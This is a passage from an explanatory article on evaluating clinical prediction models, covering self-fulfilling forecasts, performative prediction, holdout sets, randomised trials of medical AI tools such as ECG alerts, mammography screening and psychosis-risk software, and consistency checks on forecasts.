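| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | Treated, 40 survive | Untreated, 20 survive |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The hospital has withdrawn treatment from the only patients who benefited from it, and 20 more of them die within six months. Yet the model now ranks patients better, because those it predicted would do badly are doing even worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example from real clinical decisions, in which a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. A psychosis clinic with few therapy places could make the same mistake if it reserved those places for the patients with the best forecasts.

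### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this happens in a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, and the mix of patients stays the same. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, so one group gets treatment and the other does not.

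Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. In their setting, this always happens if treatment does not make the forecast event less likely in either group. A model is harmful if doctors withdraw treatment from a group it helped or give it to a group it hurts. The radiotherapy model is both self-fulfilling and harmful. These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on old records, so even an excellent external validation would not have ruled out the harm.

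A falling AUC can likewise be good news. Suppose the psychosis clinic also has 100 patients with a 10% risk, whom it leaves untreated. Treating only the 100 patients at 50% prevents 25 cases, but it makes the two groups more alike, and the AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.63. The meaning of a change in AUC therefore depends on whom doctors treated before:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
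|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

A calibration check does not distinguish the harmful radiotherapy model from the successful psychosis model, because both would fail it. The radiotherapy model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. The psychosis model forecast a rate of 50%, and the actual rate was 25%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated in use only if, in each group, the treatment did not change or had no effect. In their setting, a model that is calibrated both on the old data and in use has not improved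 anyone's outcome.

The proofs do not apply directly to real clinics, which already treat some patients and not others and whose models use many features, but the warning probably still applies. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general theory. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for a model, and D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that result when people act on it. The model's performative risk is its average error on those outcomes:

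PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is one case with its outcome, and ℓ is the error on that case, such as the squared difference used in the Brier score. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the outcomes it would cause. A model is performatively stable if no other model fits the outcomes caused by the first one better, so retraining it on those outcomes produces the same model.

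A stable model can still be bad for patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The higher the forecast, the more treatment the person gets. A forecast of 30% could be stable, because it leads to a mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. To extend the example, suppose a clinic has many patients with these same risks. It treats half of them if the forecast is 30%, and changes that share in proportion to the forecast.

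| Forecast for every patient | Share treated | Share who become ill | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (stable) | 50% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 36% (optimal) | 60% | 26% | 0.202 |
| 50% (true risk without treatment) | 83% | 17% | 0.250 |

The stable forecast looks perfectly calibrated. The optimal forecast scores slightly better by overstating the risk, because the extra treatment it prompts makes illness rarer and so easier to predict. The forecast of the true risk without treatment keeps the most patients well but gets the worst score.

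This also undermines proper scores such as the Brier score, which normally reward a forecaster for reporting the correct probability. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the outcome rate it produces. In the table, the incentive to exaggerate happens to help patients. If forecasts were self-fulfilling, the same scoring rule could reward a forecaster for making a bad outcome more certain.

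Retraining does not help either. If the clinic starts with the correct forecast of 50%, only 17% of patients become ill, so a model retrained on those results forecasts 17%. The clinic then treats just over a quarter of its patients, and 39% become ill. The forecasts swing back and forth before settling at 30%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles when the error measure is well behaved and outcomes do not react too strongly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions the stable model is also close to the optimal one, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse.

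### What a 60% risk can mean

Much of the confusion comes from forecasts that do not specify a treatment. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this matters, using data on 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the ten-year risk of death was about 43% if transplants continued as usual, but 59% to 62% if nobody received one. The chance of dying before getting a transplant was 34%. These are all reasonable answers to a patient who asks about the risk of dying.

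A 60% forecast for the 19-year-old could likewise mean any of three things. In the table, Y is 1 if the patient becomes psychotic, X is what the clinic knows at the first visit, and a superscript marks the outcome the patient would have under a particular treatment.

| Claim | In symbols | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% under usual care | P(Y = 1 given X) | Outcomes of similar patients whose clinicians did not see the forecasts |
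| 60% without treatment | P(Y⁰ = 1 given X) | Patients randomly assigned to no treatment, or untreated patients after adjustment for why they went untreated |
| 60% under treatment a | P(Yᵃ = 1 given X) | Patients randomly assigned to a, or patients who received it after a similar adjustment |

A claim about what will happen under usual care is the easiest to test, but it is a poor guide to treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues (2024) describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Its developers hoped it would identify patients who could safely stay at home. The model gave people with asthma a low risk, but these patients had survived because hospitals had often given them intensive care. The predictions were accurate under usual care, but using them to send these patients home could have been fatal.

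### Ways to recover the missing risk

Silent deployment tests the usual-care claim, because forecasts hidden from clinicians cannot affect treatment. The results hold only if usual care stays the same, and they gradually go out of date once clinicians begin to see the forecasts. Silent deployment can't measure the risk without treatment, since clinicians still treat the patients they worry about. It also delays any benefit the model might bring.

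A clinic can keep collecting such evidence by randomly choosing a group of patients, often called a holdout set, whose clinicians don't see the forecasts. These patients can have the same treatments as everyone else. Researchers then test and retrain the model on this group alone. Patients who had a forecast but no treatment are not a substitute, because the forecast may be why their clinicians didn't treat them.

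Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best size for a group that receives no forecasts of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. The group needs to be large enough to make the next model accurate, but not so large that too many women miss out on the current model's forecasts. Their main estimate was about 10,300 of 400,000 pregnancies over five years, or 2.6%.

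Psychosis services have far fewer patients. If clinics saw 700 new high-risk patients a year, about as many as AMP SCZ recruited, and withheld the forecast for one in ten, they would need seven years to gather the 500 patients who might yield 100 transitions. Withholding half the forecasts would cut this to about a year and a half. Either way, the last patients would need another two years of follow-up. The method also assumes that clinicians do not apply what they learn from the model to patients in the holdout set. Randomising whole clinics reduces that problem, but the clinics may differ in other ways.

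Researchers without a holdout set can try to adjust for treatment statistically. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have severe symptoms and a 70% risk of psychosis if untreated, while the other 50 have mild symptoms and a 30% risk. The average untreated risk is 50%. Clinicians treat 40 of the severe patients and 10 of the mild ones. Among those left untreated, 7 of the 10 severe patients and 12 of the 40 mild ones become psychotic, which is 19 of 50, or 38%. A model that correctly predicted the 50% average would appear to overstate the risk.

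Weighting can correct this, much as it corrects for patients who drop out. Each untreated severe patient counts as five severe patients, and each untreated mild patient counts as 1.25 mild patients. The weighted count is 7 × 5 + 12 × 1.25 = 50 cases per 100 patients, which is the true untreated risk.

This works only under three assumptions, which van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues set out. Exchangeability means that the researchers have measured everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If clinicians also reacted to a patient's frightened look that nobody recorded, the answer will be wrong. Positivity means that some patients of every kind went untreated. If clinicians had treated all 50 severe patients, there would be no untreated severe patients from whom to estimate the risk. Consistency means that patients' risk without treatment is the same as it would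 be if the treatment did not exist. Exchangeability is usually the hardest to defend, and no data can confirm it.

Adding treatment to a model as another predictor does not avoid these assumptions. PREDICT, a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke, gives one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets an 11% risk over five years. If a user changes the entry to show no tablets, the predicted risk falls to 8%. The tablets are unlikely to cause the higher risk. Doctors probably prescribed them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include.

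The most ambitious remedy is to forecast the outcome under each available treatment option, which researchers call counterfactual prediction or prediction under interventions. *Risk-based decision making* (2023) says that such a forecast must specify the patients and setting, the treatment options, the outcome and its time limit, and the information used. For the 19-year-old, the forecast might give a two-year risk of 60% without treatment and 40% with a course of psychological therapy. In the radiotherapy example, it would have shown that patients with fast-growing tumours had a 40% chance of survival with treatment and 20% without, so the hospital would have had no reason to withdraw the treatment.

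Each patient can follow only one of these paths, so researchers have to test the forecasts on groups. Randomised trials provide the cleanest data, but they are often small and exclude many ordinary patients. Clinic records cover more people, but using them requires the same assumptions as statistical adjustment, as well as a record of when each treatment started and stopped. Bonnett and colleagues' pooled psychosis data would be a poor basis for this because they lack treatment records for most patients.

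### Antipsychotics before psychosis

Treatment and outcome are particularly hard to separate in psychosis because doctors sometimes prescribe antipsychotics to patients who have not crossed the threshold. Raballo, Poletti and Preti (2023), in *The temporal dynamics of transition to psychosis in individuals at clinical high-risk*, cite meta-analyses in which high-risk patients already taking these drugs were more likely to become psychotic. According to *Exposure to Antipsychotics in Youths at Clinical High Risk for Psychosis*, such patients also have worse symptoms and lower functioning when they first arrive. Doctors are probably medicating the patients they fear for most, so the higher risk does not show that the drugs cause psychosis. A model that used prescriptions as a predictor could mislead in the same way as PREDICT, by making it seem safer to stop the drug.

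Prescriptions can also make the outcome harder to define. Pelizza, Leuci and colleagues (2024), in *Baseline antipsychotic prescription and short-term outcome indicators*, raise the possibility that needing antipsychotics at the first assessment is equivalent to a transition to psychosis. Suppose that 15 of 100 high-risk patients cross the threshold for psychosis, and 10 others start an antipsychotic and never cross it. The rate of psychosis is 15% if researchers count those ten as non-psychotic, 25% if they count them as psychotic and 17% if they leave them out. A model with an average forecast of 25% would look accurate on average under the second count but much too pessimistic under the first. Raballo, Poletti and Preti (2025), in *Connecting the empirical dots on antipsychotic exposure and treatment*, call the need for these drugs during follow-up "an almost neglected issue" in high-risk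 studies.

### Telling a young person the risk

A forecast might change the outcome even if the clinic offers no treatment, because the patient may react to hearing it. The 19-year-old might give up cannabis and come back sooner if the symptoms worsen. The patient might also feel ashamed, hide the symptoms and avoid the clinic. Evans-Lacko (2018), in *Stigma and Recovery Among Young People at Risk for Psychosis*, calls early identification a potential "double-edged sword" for this reason.

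The evidence is mostly about attitudes. *Early Recognition of High Risk of Bipolar Disorder and Psychosis* describes a Swiss sample in which young people who more readily saw themselves as mentally ill had better attitudes towards medication and psychotherapy, while those who felt more stress about stigma had worse attitudes towards seeking help. The effect of the label is also hard to separate from that of the symptoms, which can themselves be embarrassing. *Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth* describes a study in which participants answered questions about shame, secrecy and discrimination separately for being told of their risk and for their symptoms. Neither study establishes whether hearing a forecast makes psychosis more or less likely.

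An experiment could find out. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and checking whether the outcomes differ. For a test at the usual 5% level, they estimate the minimum number in each group as

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where a and b are the outcome rates in the two groups. To detect a fall in psychosis from 20% to 15%, N is about 444. Even this is optimistic, because at that size the expected result only just reaches significance, so the study would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it would take roughly twice as many patients. Giving young people invented forecasts would also be indefensible. A more acceptable study would randomise whether patients who agree to take part hear their real forecast.

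### Whether clinics may withhold forecasts

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case against withholding forecasts. Doctors should act in the interests of the patient in front of them, and patients would reasonably expect a doctor to use any available accurate forecast. Withholding it may sacrifice one patient's interests to improve the model for others, possibly without that patient's consent.

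This objection assumes that the forecast would help, but nobody yet knows whether it would for psychosis. Solmi and colleagues found few studies that had tested this, and a forecast might lead to needless drugs and worry instead of timely help. When experts are genuinely uncertain which of two options is better for patients (clinical equipoise), choosing between them at random is usually considered ethical.

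That defence holds only until someone shows that the forecasts help. After that, a clinic would have to justify withholding them on the grounds that doing so keeps the model accurate. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this can be the more ethical choice, because it confines the harm to a small group, whereas the alternatives leave everyone with worse forecasts. Chislett and colleagues think it depends on the danger to patients. They see a possible case for withholding the scores of SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year. For Epic's sepsis model, where a missed warning could kill within hours, they consider withholding scores a gross violation of research ethics.

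Psychosis falls between the two. It usually develops slowly enough for clinicians to notice a decline, but an episode can do lasting damage. A clinic could ask all its high-risk patients to agree to be randomly assigned to get a forecast or go without one, and monitor everyone equally closely. The patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the results might not apply to them. Asking for volunteers to go without a forecast would be worse, because the two groups would differ from the start.

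## What randomised trials can and cannot verify

A randomised trial of a model randomly selects the patients whose care the model may influence. If those patients do better than the others, using the model is probably the reason. The trial therefore shows whether using the model helps patients, which is what a clinic most needs to know, but not whether the model's individual forecasts are true.

A correct forecast can be useless if there is no good treatment. *Preventing psychosis in people at clinical high risk* pooled 24 randomised trials with 3,236 people and found no treatment with a robust, lasting effect on transition to psychosis. Nine of the trials tested cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment, and gave an odds ratio for transition of 0.64 at 12 months (95% interval 0.39 to 1.06). If 14% of patients would become psychotic within a year without CBT, about 9% would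 with it, with an interval of 6% to 15%. A trial that used a model to decide who gets CBT could therefore easily find no benefit, even if the model's forecasts were perfect.

A trial can also succeed when the model's forecasts are poor. If a therapy helps everyone a little, a model that flags extra patients at random will lower the rate of psychosis because more people get therapy. To rule this out, researchers could add a comparison group in which the same number of patients, chosen at random or by a simple rule, get the extra therapy.

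Researchers can still learn about accuracy from a trial if they calculate a forecast for every patient but hide the control group's forecasts. The control group then serves as a holdout set.

### Randomising patients, clinicians or clinics

The simplest design randomises patients. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a model that uses electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, to estimate patients' risk of death. The trial covered 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. Physicians received the model's report and warnings for patients in one group only. Because there were only 39 physicians, many probably treated patients in both groups. If they also used what they learned from the warnings when treating control patients, the trial understated the benefit.

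Randomising clinicians reduces this problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through standardised diagnostic cases, some with a large language model and some without. Median scores were similar, at 76% with the model and 74% without.

Colleagues in the same clinic still talk to each other, so some researchers randomise whole clinics. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomised 205 British general practices. This design needs more patients, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other and each adds less information. The required number of patients is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes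 that lies between clinics. With 20 patients per clinic and a ρ of 0.05, the trial needs almost twice as many patients.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts without the model, and the clinics adopt it in random order. This helps with recruitment, since no clinic has to go without the model permanently. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes such a trial of a suicide-risk model in three health systems. But most of the data with the model come from later months, so researchers must separate its effect from other changes over time. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the last clinics to join will also test a different version.

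### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose a trial aims to cut the two-year rate of psychosis from 20% to 15%. The number of patients needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the rates in the two groups. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. The answer is about 900 per group.

This assumes that the average patient's risk falls by five points, but a model can help only the patients whose care it changes. In the earlier example of 1,000 high-risk patients, even a perfect model's predictions differed from the experts' for only 200, or one in five. If the rate falls by five points among those patients and stays the same for everyone else, the overall rate falls by one point, from 20% to 19%. Because the formula squares the difference, an effect one-fifth as large requires roughly 25 times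 as many patients, or slightly more in this case, about 24,600 per group.

Researchers can avoid most of this burden by randomising only the patients on whom the model and the clinician disagree. For these patients, the clinic follows either the model's or the clinician's advice, chosen at random. Everyone else gets the care that both would recommend. In the table, clinics are assumed to recruit 700 high-risk patients a year, about as many as the AMP SCZ programme did.

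| Trial | Rates compared | Patients randomised | High-risk patients recruited | Years of recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model changes everyone's care | 20% and 15% | 1,800 | 1,800 | 2.6 |
| Model changes care for one in five, all randomised | 20% and 19% | 49,300 | 49,300 | 70 |
| Only disagreements randomised | 20% and 15% | 1,800 | 9,000 | 13 |

Thirteen years is still too long for most purposes, but the number of patients needed falls quickly if the model finds patients at very high risk. If 40% of the disputed patients would become psychotic untreated and treatment cut this to 30%, about 350 patients per group would be enough.

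This design also comes closest to testing whether the model or the psychiatrist is right. It would enrol patients like the 19-year-old, for whom the model's forecast was 60% and the psychiatrist's was 15%. Some of these patients would go untreated because they were randomly assigned to the psychiatrist's decision, and their outcomes would show which forecast was more accurate for the group.

Researchers need to analyse the two kinds of disagreement separately. When only the model flags a patient, following it means more treatment, which succeeds if fewer patients develop psychosis. When only the psychiatrist flags a patient, following the model means less treatment, which succeeds if psychosis becomes no more common. Pooling the results could hide harm to one group if the other benefits. The trial also provides no evidence about patients on whom the model and psychiatrist agree, and both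 may be wrong about them.

### Randomising the treatment itself

Another design divides patients by predicted risk and then randomises the treatment within each group. Suppose a model gives 300 of 1,000 patients a high forecast and 700 a low one, and half of each group gets therapy. The results might be:

| Forecast | Became psychotic without therapy | Became psychotic with therapy | Cases prevented per 100 treated |
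|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 of 150 (40%) | 45 of 150 (30%) | 10 |
| Low | 35 of 350 (10%) | 26 of 350 (7%) | 3 |

The column without therapy tests the forecasts, because chance alone decided who went untreated. If the model's high forecasts averaged 60%, it overstated the untreated risk by half. Comparing the two columns tests the therapy, and comparing the two rows shows whether the forecast helps a clinic decide whom to treat. But the example is too small to settle these questions. Among patients with high forecasts, the 95% interval for the therapy's benefit runs from about −1 to 21 percentage points.

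A cheaper version randomises only the people the model flags. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, reported in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, AI selected women who were then randomised to screening with or without an extra MRI scan. This kind of trial can show that the scan helps the women the AI picks, but it cannot show that the AI picked the right women without similar data on those it didn't pick.

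### Heart alerts that doctors used or ignored

Lin and colleagues' trial is the best evidence that an AI forecast can save lives. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the result was barely statistically significant. The benefit appeared mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69.

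The high-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care, which may explain part of the benefit, although Lin and colleagues say the precise mechanism is still unclear. Only 0.2% of the high-risk patients in the alert group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the control group. This large difference probably comes from about 20 deaths, because the model flagged only around a tenth of patients. Several of the researchers may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the software.

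The control group provides separate evidence that the forecasts were informative. Lin and colleagues found that, among patients whose physicians received no warnings, a high-risk ECG was strongly associated with death from heart attacks, cancer and sepsis. But the trial did not compare the model's forecasts with physicians' own. Physicians may already have known that many of these patients were dying, especially those with advanced cancer.

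A similar system had no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested a model meant to detect hearts that pump too little blood. Doctors ordered an ultrasound of the heart for 17.1% of patients in the AI group and 17.3% in the control group, and death rates did not differ significantly either. Because the model did not lead to more scans, even correct warnings were unlikely to help patients.

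The same problem affected TRICORDER on a much larger scale. The practices in one group received stethoscopes that record heart sounds and a short ECG, which AI checks for three conditions. After 12 months, these practices had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the control practices (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). But Kelshiker and colleagues counted only 12,725 examinations with the device in practices with 701,933 registered patients, or fewer than two per 100 patients. Even if the device had tripled the rate of diagnosis among 2% of patients with average risk, the overall rate would have risen by only 4%, too little for the trial to detect reliably. In Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, one of the researchers says that some practices used the device less over time.

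Patients whom doctors examined with the device were more likely to receive a diagnosis, but doctors chose whom to examine and probably picked people with symptoms, so this difference is not a reliable measure of the device's effect. The randomised comparison avoids this bias by counting every patient in the group their practice was randomly assigned to, whether or not anyone used the device. Researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis.

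*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes the same pattern in an English trial that used machine learning to find people at high risk of an irregular heartbeat. Doctors diagnosed this or a related problem in 5.63% of the high-risk people offered testing and 4.93% of those in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those who took the test, they diagnosed 9.41%. The two trials show that offering a correct forecast may achieve little if few people act on it, but they do not show that either algorithm was wrong.

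### Cancers that appear between screenings

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening. Doctors can soon confirm a cancer that screening detects, but a missed cancer may not come to light for up to two years. Doctors call these interval cancers because they appear between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues made the frequency of these cancers the main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

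The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that, in the early results, radiologists with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and had 44% less reading to do.

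Those figures did not show whether the extra cancers would have caused harm. Some breast cancers grow too slowly to do so, and finding them can lead to needless treatment. If the AI was catching dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should have appeared between screenings, as interval cancers. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval, 1.18, is just inside that limit. The trial therefore shows that AI support is not much worse than two radiologists by this measure, but it does not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers.

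Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If all the extra cancers found with AI had been harmless and the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement could therefore have occurred even if AI prevented no interval cancers. There is some reason to think AI did better than this, since the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48).

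The last woman joined the trial in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026, just over three years later.

### Suicide-risk alerts

Researchers can get a faster answer by measuring what clinicians do. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested alerts in three neurology clinics in the United States. A model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. When the risk was at least 2%, the clinician got, at random, either a pop-up that interrupted their work or a note in the patient's record.

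Clinicians chose to ask about suicide in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and in 12 of 307 with the quiet note (4%). They documented an assessment in only 63 of the 121, or 22% of all visits with the pop-up. That was still well above the 8% in the same clinics a year earlier, although that comparison was not randomised.

The trial does not show whether the alerts prevent suicide attempts. Walsh and colleagues needed only 75 patients per group to detect a rise in screening from 5% to 20%. By the formula above, detecting a one-quarter fall in attempts, from 3.4% to 2.55%, would take about 6,300 per group. The researchers call for larger trials with ordinary care as the comparison.

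The model's average forecast in the trial was about 3.4%, which implies around 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients. The researchers found no record of any attempt, or even of suicidal thoughts, within 30 days. Prevention cannot explain this, because clinicians with the quiet note rarely asked about suicide and their patients had no recorded attempts either. Perhaps some attempts never reached the hospital's records. If not, the model greatly overstated the risk in these clinics, even though the alerts did what the researchers wanted.

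### Trials in depression and early psychosis

The University of Oxford (2026) announced that PETRUSHKA, its tool for helping people with depression choose an antidepressant, was the first clinical prediction tool in mental health to prove effective. The tool combines clinical information with patients' preferences about side effects. According to the trial registry ISRCTN, it then shows the patient and their doctor the three most suitable drugs in ranked order.

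The PETRUSHKA trial randomised 540 people in Brazil, Canada and the UK. After eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27% in usual care. At 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group scored about two points lower on a 27-point depression scale. This result is less certain, because fewer than half the patients in each group provided a score and everyone knew which group they were in.

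PETRUSHKA is good evidence that using the tool helps people stay on their medication. It is weaker evidence that the predictions are accurate, because people may be more likely to keep taking a drug they helped choose, even if the ranking has little value. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask every patient about their preferences and then randomise whether the ranking came from the model or from a standard guideline.

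No randomised trial has yet reported whether care guided by a model's forecasts prevents transition to psychosis. The closest is CARE, a German trial of software called pronia.ai. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer-assisted Risk Evaluation in the Early Detection of Psychotic Disorders (CARE)* lists 260 high-risk patients aged 16 to 40. The software forecasts each patient's risk of psychosis and their social functioning after a year. Therapists and patients see the forecasts and may use them to choose between 16 and 24 sessions of a therapy based on CBT. Patients in the control group return to their usual doctors. In March 2025, CenterWatch's *Computer-assisted Risk Evaluation in the Early Detection of Psychotic Disorders* listed the trial as active but no longer recruiting.

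If the CARE group does better, the trial will not show whether the forecasts helped, because that group also gets extra tests, access to a specialist centre and a course of therapy that the control group is not offered. A trial of the forecasts alone would give everyone the same tests and access to therapy, then randomise whether the therapist saw the model's output.

CARE is also small. If 14% of the control group become psychotic within a year, treatment must cut the rate to about 4% for a trial with 130 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A null result would therefore be weak evidence against the software. Other outcomes may be more informative. In *Enhancing early detection and treatment of psychosis in Germany*, Philipsen, Frodl and colleagues plan to measure costs and quality of life as well as cases of psychosis prevented.

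Other projects are further from an answer. ISRCTN lists a study of P Risk, an algorithm that searches general practice records for people likely to develop psychosis, but the study tests only whether using it is feasible and acceptable. Tundra Space's *PsyCARE Trial* describes a trial of training adapted to each person's needs and abilities, in 500 people with early psychosis. The trial is due to finish in 2029, and its main outcome is how well people function.

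### What researchers must report

Readers can interpret a trial of AI only if they know which model it tested and how people used it. Three guidelines ask for this information:

| Guideline | Applies to | Main additions for AI |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Plans for randomised trials | The model's version and intended use, how staff will collect its input data, how its output will feed into decisions, and how researchers will analyse its errors |
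| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reports of completed trials | The same details as they turned out in practice, how staff handled poor or missing data, and whether others can obtain the model or its code |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small early studies on live patients | Who used the system and with what training, how far they followed its advice, any errors or safety problems, and any changes made to the system during the study |

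A trial can follow all the reporting rules and still measure the wrong outcome. When a trial finds no benefit, the most useful detail is often how far clinicians followed the model's advice. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the model was useless or clinicians ignored it.

### When the model changes

By the time a trial's results are published, the model it tested is often out of date. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. This suggests that the new version would do at least as well in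 a trial like MASAI, but gives no reason to expect fewer interval cancers.

Regulators have begun to plan for updates. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and the possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release.

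Such plans suit modest changes, such as retraining a psychosis model on recent patients, but are a poor fit for replacing it with a different language model. A test on stored data cannot show whether clinicians will respond to the new version as they did to the old one. They might trust it more because its explanations are fluent, or ignore it because it raises too many alarms. A small randomised trial like Walsh and colleagues' could check this within months by measuring clinicians' actions.

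Randomising treatment lets researchers reuse a trial's data to test later models. In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 patients were randomly assigned to therapy. Suppose a new model, given the same stored records, would recommend therapy for a different 300. About 150 of them received it, and about 350 of the other 700 did not. These 500 patients got the care the new model would have chosen, and they got it by chance, so their outcomes estimate what would happen if a clinic followed the model. If 52 of the 150 and 25 of the 350 became psychotic, the estimated rate is 77 in 500, or 15.4%. The same calculation gives 16% for the old model and 19% if nobody gets therapy.

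In this example, the new model is clearly better at prediction. Among untreated patients, it flags 70 of the 95 who become psychotic, while the old one flags 60. But using the new model instead of the old one lowers the rate of psychosis by only 0.6 percentage points, because the therapy prevents just a quarter of cases. A trial comparing the two models would need about 58,000 patients in each group to detect that difference.

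## Checks that need no outcome

Tests on old records, locked forecasts and randomised trials depend on finding out what happened to patients, but overseers can run some checks on the day of the forecast. They can look for contradictions among a model's forecasts, compare its answers with those of other judges, reward it for answers that help predict other judges' answers, or ask specialists which answers they can rule out. These checks can expose errors quickly and cheaply, but none can confirm that a patient's risk is 60%.

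### Forecasts that contradict each other

Some sets of forecasts cannot all be right, whatever happens. Anyone who becomes psychotic within 12 months has also done so within 24, so the 12-month risk cannot exceed the 24-month risk. Rewording a patient's notes without changing their meaning should not change the forecast. The overall risk must also equal the weighted average of the risks in each possible situation:

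P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not B) P(not B)

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of psychosis within two years at 60%. In separate sessions, it puts the risk at 50% if the patient is still using cannabis in six months and 30% if not, and it gives a 50% chance that the patient will still be using it. These three answers imply an overall risk of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 40%, not 60%. At least one of the four answers must be wrong by nine percentage points or more, because smaller changes could not make them agree. The check does not show which one is wrong.

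If forecasts contradict each other, someone can place a set of bets against them that profits whatever happens, called a Dutch book. Suppose a model gives a 40% risk of psychosis within 12 months and a 35% risk within 24 months. A bettor could sell a £1 bet on the first for 40p and buy a £1 bet on the second for 35p, leaving 5p. If psychosis begins in the first year, the two £1 payouts cancel out and the bettor keeps the 5p. The same is true if it never begins, because neither bet pays out. If it begins in the second year, only the bet the bettor bought pays out, so the bettor gains another £1. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts is free of contradictions exactly when no such bets exist.

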